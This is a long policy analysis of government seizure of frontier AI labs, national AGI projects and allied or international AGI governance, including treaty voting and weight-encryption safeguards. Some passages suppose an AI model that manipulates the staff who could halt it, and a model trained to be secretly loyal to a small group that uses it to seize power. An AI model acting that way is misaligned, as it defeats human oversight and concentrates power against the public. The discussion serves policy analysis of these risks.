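The June export order worked far faster. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans. By midnight it had turned both models off for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

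The order even covered foreigners who worked at Anthropic (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). After two weeks, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, Tech Policy Press reported. If the order had stayed in force during a takeoff, it could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from using the models that were speeding up their work.

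Few people had to agree to the order beforehand. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. BIS often sends this kind of letter to companies that export chips or chipmaking equipment to China, Just Security reported. It is less clear whether such a letter can cover access to a model. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expressed more doubt, because BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing controlled technology. The government lifted the order before the question was settled.

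An export order can stop a company from using or selling its best model, but it does not enable the government to build the next one.

### What the government would have to capture

The model weights are the easiest part of a company's lead to take. The Pentagon and its contractors already ran Claude from copies that Anthropic could not reach. But those copies do not improve. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. At the usual pace of progress, a model that was at the frontier when the government took it would be 7 ECI points behind six months later, and at ten times that pace it would be 70 points behind.

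The government would also need compute. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies, so seizing Anthropic would not give the government the data centres it uses. The government could take over the rental contracts, or use Title I of the Defense Production Act to claim capacity, but a cloud company might then have to take chips away from another American AI developer.

Researchers are harder to keep than chips, because they can resign and the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. In the Anthropic dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Signing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, but it suggests that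 a government might struggle to replace one company's staff with another's.

Some of what researchers know is not written down. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons programme needed a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish warheads, but it had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and most of the people who understood it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material did not work properly until they discovered that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. A frontier training run involves many more choices than making one material, and a company changes its methods every few months. Detailed logs would help a new team, but the team would still have to learn which of the recorded choices mattered.

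### If a third of the researchers leave

Suppose the government seizes the leading American company when it is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company, and all three have been improving at the same pace. New management and security checks stop the company's research for a month, which cuts its leads to two months and five months. A third of its researchers then join the American rival. The two American companies had the same number of researchers before the seizure.

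The table shows how long each rival takes to catch up after the seizure, depending on how much the departures slow the company's research. Every row uses the same assumption about the American rival's gains from its new staff.

| Effect of staff on research | Speed of the seized company | Speed of the American rival | American rival draws level | Chinese company draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
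| Output rises with the square root of staff | 82% | 115% | 7 months | 28 months |
| Output is proportional to staff | 67% | 133% | 4 months | 16 months |
| Those who left did half the work | 50% | 150% | 3 months | 11 months |

In every row, the American rival catches up with the seized company long before the Chinese company does. Within months, the seized company would be only the second-best AI company in the country. The United States would still lead China, but through a company the government had not seized. To keep control of the lead, the government would have to seize that company too, or merge the two.

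The country does worse if the researchers do not join a domestic rival. If they retire or move to a country outside the American bloc, the last column is a better guide to how long the national lead would last. The same is true if the leading company was so far ahead that no domestic rival could make much use of its former staff.

A government that took over a company could lose researchers even if none resigned in protest, because requiring security clearances could exclude many foreign staff on the first day. Clearances also take time. Anthropic needed 18 months to get one for its facilities, longer than many possible takeoffs.

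Losing staff matters less as AI does more of the research. If AI did four-fifths of the work, and the people who stayed could direct it well, losing a third of the researchers would cut output by only about 7 percent. The Chinese company would then need more than six years to catch up. A lead might therefore be easiest for a government to capture late in a takeoff. By then, though, a month's interruption could lose the company first place, since OpenAI needed only eight days to catch Anthropic in November.

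### How China directs its AI companies

The Chinese government has more ways to influence a private company and faces almost no resistance in court. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. Communist Party committees operate inside large private companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have also had to register many of their models with the internet regulator, which can delay a launch. That rule does not cover models a company uses only for its own research, so the regulator has much the same blind spot as Western governments.

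The Chinese government's control over researchers is probably its biggest advantage in taking over a company's lead. The United States could not stop a third of a company's staff from resigning, while China already restricts leading AI researchers' travel. A Chinese researcher might leave a seized company for a domestic competitor, but the government could tell competitors not to hire them.

A state can stop a company more easily than it can make one succeed. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, reportedly with official encouragement, the chips were unreliable and the attempt failed.

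Heavy control also has drawbacks that appear later. Investment in Chinese technology start-ups fell sharply after the crackdown that began with Ant. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became a leading AI company with little state direction. Its founder might have been more cautious if he had expected the state to take it over. If China gained the lead, the state could probably secure the weights and the staff within days, but researchers who cannot leave might then have less reason to take risks or to tell officials that a project is failing.

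### For and against public control

Advocates of public ownership argue that a technology this powerful should belong to people voters can remove from office. Trump and Hegseth made a version of this argument when they said elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Public control could also improve security, since few private companies can protect their model weights against a determined foreign intelligence service. And if AI eventually did most of the economy's work, private ownership could leave nearly all the income with a few shareholders.

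The government could take the more modest step of taking equity stakes in AI companies. If these companies earned $1 trillion a year in profit and the government owned a tenth of them, its share would be $100 billion, or about $290 for each American. A seat on the board would also give officials early warning of a takeoff. But a government that profits from a company has a reason to treat it leniently and to favour it over competitors. The Intel deal gave the public a share of any profits but almost no say in the company, because the government promised to vote with the board.

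Opponents of a takeover argue that private competition put American companies ahead, and that investors would spend less on data centres if they expected the government to take them. That drop in spending would start before any seizure. A government might also be bad at controlling software. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and the June order seems to support this.

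The most serious objection to a government takeover is that it would concentrate power. A private company with a very large lead still has to obey courts, pay taxes and rely on others for electricity and protection. If the government took over that company, the same people would control the most capable AI, the police and the army. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, are among those that could most help a government stay in power against its citizens' wishes. Restricting the government to "any lawful use" would be a limited safeguard, because a government with a majority in the legislature can change the law.

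This makes a strong case for security rules, inspectors and emergency powers that stop short of ownership, at least while several companies share the lead. The case is weaker if one company pulls far ahead, because a chief executive whom nobody can remove could be as dangerous as a president. Congress could try to limit a takeover by setting an end date, as it did with the railways, which returned to their owners in March 1920. Such a date would be much harder to enforce after the government had spent years in sole control of the world's most capable AI.

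## Judging proposals for a single national AGI project

A national AGI project would pool a country's compute, staff and security in one state-led programme to build AGI. If the government took over only one AI company, it would still be competing with the others. Most explicit proposals are American, and they usually take the Manhattan Project as their model.

### Who has called for one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for a single national AGI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees. The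 project might be a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

Aschenbrenner thought a single national project was the least bad option. He argued that private companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. If safety tests gave ambiguous results during an intelligence explosion, developers might also need to delay a training run by three months, which competing companies would find hard to agree on. He did not expect the government to be especially competent, but he trusted courts, elections and military law more than the labs' own governance arrangements, which had failed their first test.

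As of December 2026, about half of this forecast has come true. The government tests some models before release, briefly forced one company to switch off its best models, and is fighting the same company in court. But no leading labs have merged, and the White House accord of September left the labs' own boards in charge of oversight.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It also suggested multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their supplies. It did not say whether the companies should merge, who would be in charge, or what the programme would do once it had AGI. By February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project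 Mindset*).

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and puts the Energy Department in charge of connecting its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories on one platform. Researchers are to use the platform in areas such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. The department has 270 days from the order to show the platform working on at least one problem.

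The Genesis Mission is a national project to use AI in science, and it differs from a national AGI project in almost every way that matters for a takeoff. It does not merge AI companies or limit what they train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed cooperation agreements with the Department of Energy in December 2025 but kept their own models, researchers and plans.

The department also has too little compute to compete with them. The largest AI machine it has announced, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is due to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

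The Genesis Mission could still grow into an AGI project, because the Energy Department already has guarded sites, scientists with security clearances and experience with secret weapons research. A change of direction would be visible from outside, because the department would need to obtain frontier model weights, claim commercial data centres on a large scale, or recruit the people who now train models at private labs.

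### China and South Korea

China has a tradition of state-led technical projects dating back to its nuclear weapons and first satellite, but its leading AI models come from competing companies. China's closest equivalent to a Manhattan Project is in chipmaking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen build a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells. Huawei coordinated the network of companies and institutes involved. The government wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

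It makes sense for China to centralise work on lithography, the part of AI where it is furthest behind. A lithography machine has a clear specification and a foreign example to copy, while no such example exists for AGI. Signs of a Chinese AGI project would include Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent handing over large amounts of compute, or researchers from several companies quietly moving to one site.

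South Korea has tried something between a merger and an open market. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national foundation models and gave them access to chips and data. It planned to use regular evaluations to cut the five teams to two by 2027. This plan allows for several approaches at the start, when nobody knows which is best, and concentrates compute later.

### Five questions

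Anyone judging a proposal should ask how much compute it pools, who runs it, how it is secured, how rivals will respond, and who can check it. The table applies these questions to the three American examples.

| Question | Aschenbrenner's Project | The commission's programme | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute? | All that Western labs can find, plus a trillion-dollar cluster | Unspecified | Energy Department machines and some commercial capacity |
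| Who runs it? | Government, through a joint venture or contracts | Unspecified | Energy Department |
| How is it secured? | Vetting, constant monitoring, isolated sites | Unspecified | Federal rules for classified work and cybersecurity |
| How do rivals respond? | They race and try to steal the weights | They are already racing | Not addressed |
| Who checks it? | Congress, courts and the military chain of command | Congress, through its budget | The president, through annual reports |

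Two proposals with the same name can therefore have little in common. The commission's programme could consist only of generous contracts for several competing companies, which would leave the within-country lag roughly as it is. Aschenbrenner's would eliminate that lag, since it would leave only one American project.

### What pooling is worth

Merging labs gives the new project compute that each lab would otherwise have had to wait for. To calculate the time saved, we can use the earlier formula for China's compute gap, with R as the multiple by which the merger raises a lab's compute. Merging three labs with equal compute, each growing fourfold a year, would save about 9.5 months.

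Fourfold annual growth in computing power is still a fair assumption. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so computing power should be growing roughly fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI.

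That pace cannot last while the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The big labs have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. Once they use most of it, they will have to slow down, and a merger will then save more time than it would now.

Real labs also have unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for xAI. Some of these estimates are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

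| Merger | Multiple of compute | Months saved at 5× a year | At 4× | At 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal labs | 3.0 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, compared with OpenAI alone | 2.6 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 12.5 |
| All five, compared with OpenAI alone | 3.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| All five, compared with Anthropic alone | 5.1 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 21.5 |

These are months of compute growth. If they convert to months of capability in the same proportion as China's two lags, the 10.9 months in the third row equal only two or three months of capability. A merger that disrupted research for three months could therefore cancel out its entire gain, and mergers of large organisations usually disrupt work for longer than that.

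Pooling compute would be worth more if AI did most of the research. In the earlier growth model, with λ (the power to which compute is raised) at 0.5, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. A takeoff that took OpenAI six months alone would then take the merged project just over three. Bureaucracy would have to make research 47 percent less productive to cancel the gain. With λ at 0.3, the takeoff would take about four months, and a 31 percent loss of productivity would cancel the gain.

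A merged project might also stop serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. This could double the compute available for research. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling it is equivalent to another six months of growth. But cutting off customers would remove the revenue that pays for new chips and leave the rest of the economy without the best AI.

The loss of variety is harder to quantify. Suppose each of three labs independently has a 30 percent chance of making a major discovery in a given year, such as the reasoning methods behind o1. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent. If the merged project follows a single plan, its chance may be close to 30 percent. Good management can avoid some of this loss. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium and also made plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. It could afford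 the duplication because money was nearly unlimited, whereas in an AGI project each separate team would take chips from the others.

The gain also happens only once. If the merged project's compute then tripled each year, while OpenAI's would have quadrupled on its own, the project's advantage would last a little over four years. If the project's compute only doubled each year, the advantage would last less than two years.

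### How large a project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out what the United States could do by the end of 2027 if it consolidated private AI compute and spent as large a share of its economy as it had on earlier national projects. Manhattan Project spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA spending peaked at 0.8 percent during the Apollo programme, equivalent to $244 billion.

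The estimate was made in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers gave 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹, which is 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the normal trend. Consolidation alone would account for about one of those years, close to the 11 to 14 months in the table above, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

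The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, but electricity would not stop the project because developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. Berg and Ho were more concerned about time, because labs usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money does not shorten those experiments much. A war over Taiwan could prompt Washington to start the project but also cut off the supply of chips at the same time.

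Private companies have since approached this scale without a national project, which makes the argument that only a government can afford AGI much weaker than it was in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects more than ten gigawatts in 2027. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times the Apollo-sized budget. In The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the $100 billion a year committed to OpenAI's Stargate data centres already looked like a step towards a Manhattan Project.

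A government could collect more compute than any merger of AI labs. The five largest American labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest is in the United States, where it is used to recommend videos, serve smaller developers or run open-weight models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A proposal that covers only the AI labs would miss most of the chips, but including the cloud companies would disrupt a large part of the economy.

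### Racing at home and with China

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful analysis of whether to centralise. By "Western" they mostly mean American, since the leading projects are in the US. They compare how one project and several would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

The simplest argument for merging the companies is that a single project would have no domestic competitor. Companies that fear losing first place have a reason to skimp on safety, and OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 in eight days, which shows how little time a leader may have. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because teams inside the project would still compete and because a government could regulate several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because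 rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products.

This part of their argument depends on regulation that the United States does not have. A company that broke the September accord to keep up with a competitor would mainly risk its reputation.

A national project could lengthen or shorten America's lead over China. A longer lead would give the project more time to slow down at the dangerous point, when AI begins to surpass people, so speeding up early could allow more caution later. But China might centralise in response, and could well do it faster. The project might also become bureaucratic, or provoke China to blockade Taiwan. Politically, a president who had created the project to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause.

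China's compute somewhat limits its response. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's broader count, which includes rented chips, was 2.8 million. A Chinese project that pooled all of this compute would therefore have 0.6 to 1.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. If the five American labs also merged, they would have two to six times as much as the Chinese project.

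The case for an American merger is much stronger if China is going to pool its compute anyway. If China would do so only in response to an American merger, the United States might give up domestic competition and end up with a more dangerous rival. Chinese compute is spread over many companies, so a merger there could multiply the best lab's resources by more than the American merger would.

### Security and the concentration of power

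A single project would have fewer networks to defend than several labs, and the government would give it the best protection available. But Hadshar and Davidson note that it would be a more attractive target, so serious attacks might begin earlier. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. They conclude that centralising would probably keep model weights from terrorists and small states, but they doubt it would stop China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

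The Manhattan Project shows that strict secrecy can fail. It had guards, censorship and isolated sites, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. A similar leak from an AGI project could include a working copy of the model itself.

Hadshar and Davidson see the clearest difference between one project and several in the risk of concentrated power. With no other American project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice abuses or the incentive to expose them. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. A small group might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, without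 anyone outside the project being able to find out, and use the model to seize power.

The Anthropic dispute partly supports this worry. The Pentagon soon had another supplier, but by refusing, Anthropic made the demand public and brought it before two courts. A department inside a national project could not easily have done either.

Better design could reduce the danger. A single project could let many companies compete to sell adapted versions of its models, and Congress could forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But a monopoly would sell access only as long as its leaders kept that policy, whereas competing companies sell it because they need the money.

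Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call the overall question very unclear, and they think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They add that they could be wrong if, for example, it is impossible to secure several labs properly or China lacks the compute to respond.

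### Objections to their conclusion

Some readers of the essay objected that every extra project is another chance to build a catastrophic AI. If each of five projects independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 23 percent. A single project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each of the five to pose a greater risk of catastrophe than all five together. The same calculation applies to theft, although a thief gains less from the fifth-best lab than from the best.

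The weak point of this objection is its assumption that the five labs' risks are independent. The labs use similar methods, so a safety technique that fails for one may fail for all of them, and then the total risk is closer to 5 percent than to 23. A national project would also train many models. Still, the objection is serious because it applies even if regulation keeps the companies from racing.

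Another objection is that the balance of risks depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Concentrated human power is a problem only if humans stay in control of the AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent, and thinks a single project could lower that chance, might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

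Critics also thought the essay should compare projects at the same capability rather than on the same date. A merged project might have better security and stricter tests in 2028 than any separate lab would, but if merging brought dangerous models forward by a year, the world would have a year less to prepare. The lost time counts against centralising, unless the project's leaders use their lead to slow down.

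The case for a national project also depends heavily on who would run it. With several labs, one reckless leader does limited harm as long as the others are careful and close behind. A national project has one leadership, and nobody proposing it in 2026 can know whom a president will appoint in 2029. For this reason alone, the burden of proof should probably be on those who want to merge the labs while several of them still share the lead.

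### The trouble with the nuclear analogy

The Manhattan Project created a new industry. Very few people outside governments were working on a bomb in 1940, so state money clearly sped up the work. AI already has an enormous private industry, which a national project would mostly reorganise. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, objects that historical analogies tend to comfort people because we know how those stories ended, as with the Cold War arms race, which did not destroy the world. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, he adds that AI came out of search engines and advertising, and that these private origins are the really new part of the danger.

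The Manhattan Project also began with better-understood science. Physicists already knew the principles of nuclear fission and mostly had to solve engineering problems, hard as those were. Money and secrecy help most when people know what they are building, and AI researchers are less sure what would produce AGI or how to make it safe.

Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, finds one part of the analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have tried to limit it. But the harm from AI usually comes later, when people misuse a model that is already available. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, so rules about who makes the decision cover only part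 of the problem with AI. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with these threats, which is nearly the opposite of a programme dedicated to racing.

A national AGI project could easily combine the worst features of corporate and government control. It would take decisions about AGI away from several chief executives and might give them to one president.

### Checks inside the project

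*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the government has already centralised development and proposes ways to make it less dangerous. The proposals make it easy to stop work and hard to continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. The president could also order a halt.

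The project could continue only if a supermajority of an expert board voted for it, and Congress would have given the board legal authority. The board would vote before training, between the main stages of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet produce such evidence for very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely. A merged project could keep to these pauses more easily than a company, because no domestic competitor would overtake it.

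News of danger would also have to travel quickly. Her model for this is the American CRITIC system, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. A surrogate could argue the case so that the employee stayed anonymous.

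The other safeguards are an internal audit team, limits on how much research AI may do unsupervised, and separate groups to plan for crises with rivals and to develop ways of verifying a treaty. They would preserve the option of abandoning the race if alignment proved too hard. An employee's power to stop work could also help a saboteur, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than about an hour.

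These rules are a good test of a proposal, because an advocate who rejects all of them is asking for a faster race under one commander. The rules are weak in one respect: the people they restrain would control the most capable AI in the country. Congress could replace a board that failed only if it still knew what was happening inside the project and could enforce its orders.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the central project to the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It could then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would finish and sell them. This would avoid paying for duplicate training runs and keep some competition.

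They also propose that, in countries that do not merge their labs, the leading company should have to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Training compute grows about fivefold a year and better algorithms add perhaps another factor of three, so a tenfold difference now equals about ten months of progress. American labs are usually much closer together than that, so the rule would be a small burden on them today. If progress became ten times faster, the permitted lead would shrink to about one month.

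## Sharing frontier development among allied countries

The United States could also share frontier AI with its allies, whose companies make most of the chips that frontier AI runs on. Proposals range from loose supply-chain pacts to a single international project that would control all training of the largest models. They differ most in what allies would still have if the United States later cut them off.

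### What allies could withhold

An ally that supplies something the United States cannot replace can veto decisions about shared frontier development, while other allies can only advise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain, in which each controlled dual-use good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

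| What allies hold | Main holders | How soon a cut-off would hurt | Veto or voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Weeks to months | Veto over new chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | Nearly a veto, since Micron could replace only part of it |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | A year or more | Veto over new factories |
| Other chipmaking tools and materials | Japan | Months for materials, longer for tools | Veto over some steps |
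| Sites and cheap electricity | Canada, France, Scandinavia | Slowly | Voice |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada | Slowly | Voice |
| Money | All of them | Hardly at all | Voice |

None of these vetoes affects chips already in American data centres. If Taiwan stopped all shipments on the first day of a takeoff, American research would be about 26 percent slower after six months than if shipments had continued, and 70 percent slower after two years. These figures come from the growth model used earlier, with λ at one half, and assume that American compute would otherwise have kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Allies therefore have far more leverage in the years before a takeoff than during a short one.

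The United States could also retaliate. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in San Diego, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American forces to deter China. Belfield doubts that Britain or France could take over that role.

European governments weaken their position by bargaining separately. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe gains less from ASML than it could because it has no common industrial policy for semiconductors.

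### A partnership led by Washington

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that developed the F-35. Lockheed Martin builds the plane for the US government, and partners such as Britain, Australia and Norway share the cost. The partners belong to three tiers, and those that pay more get more of the technology, can bid for more of the work and receive their planes earlier.

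The AI partnership would begin with a pilot. Governments would agree on funding and choose companies, then promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it existed, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. They would build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it with each new generation of chips, every year or two.

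Private labs would join later. The partnership would not ban them from training their own models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time to nobody else. The United States and its rivals might eventually also use the partnership to monitor an arms-control agreement.

Allies could use the finished model over a network, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive the weights and run it themselves. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations abroad. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into the model.

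The United States would probably consult its allies and then decide without giving them a vote. A dissatisfied ally could complain or leave. The United States could also expel an ally, as it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkish companies made parts for the plane.

Belfield ranks the allied partnership above purely private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but he is candid about the partnership's weak point, which is getting the US government to agree.

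### How Intelsat divided control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the United States committed itself to a shared system although it could have built one alone. Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. For its first 15 years it was managed by COMSAT, a private company created by Congress. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and had more offers than it could accept.

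The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from gaining a monopoly, as AT&T planned a system that would mostly have served rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a group to get better terms.

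The interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of the vote. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock.

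The allies accepted American control of Intelsat partly because it was temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management away from COMSAT. Intelsat had already achieved worldwide coverage in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

Intelsat is evidence that the United States will share control of an important technology if it keeps most of the power in the early years. The comparison with an AGI project is weaker on military matters. Armed forces could build separate satellite systems for secret communications, but an AGI project could not easily separate civilian from military research, since the same model might do both.

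### One project for the largest models

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, the ally with the quickest veto, could join later but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

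The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that restricts training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A member could exceed the limit only with the project's approval, and inspectors would have to confirm that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could reach the limit in about 17 days. The rule would therefore end independent frontier training by the leading American labs. The other founding countries would give up much less, because none of their companies has recently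 set a capability record.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the training limit and did not attack members. They could use the project's models, trade in AI products and share a tenth of its equity. Half of that share would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries qualified, each would receive roughly $260 million a year plus $6 per inhabitant. Countries not in good standing could not take part in any AI-related trade.

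The founders would also have physical safeguards against an American takeover. Their leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the project would encrypt the model weights so that at least six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them. One method is Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is the value of a fifth-degree polynomial at zero and each founder gets a different point on the polynomial's curve. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five founders could learn nothing about it.

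A model must be decrypted to run, so a government that seized a working data centre might not need the other founders' points. If λ is one half, the United States would keep about 71 percent of the project's research speed by seizing the American half of its compute, and it could make up the rest with commercial data centres. The shutdown switches are therefore probably the more important safeguard, but Forethought admits that the United States might refuse them.

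### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries in good standing would share a reserved 10 percent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies that buy shares could not vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, choosing the company that develops AGI, and amending the treaty.

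Suppose the United States wants to release a model's weights. The table assumes that the other eight founders have equal shares and that the reserved 10 percent carries votes. The second-to-last column shows the result if companies buy the whole 23 percent and their shares are not counted.

| Who votes yes | Share if all equity votes | Share if companies hold 23 percent | Founders in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
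| United States alone | 52% | 68% | 1 |
| All five English-speaking founders | 60% | 77% | 5 |
| The same five and Japan | 61% | 80% | 6 |
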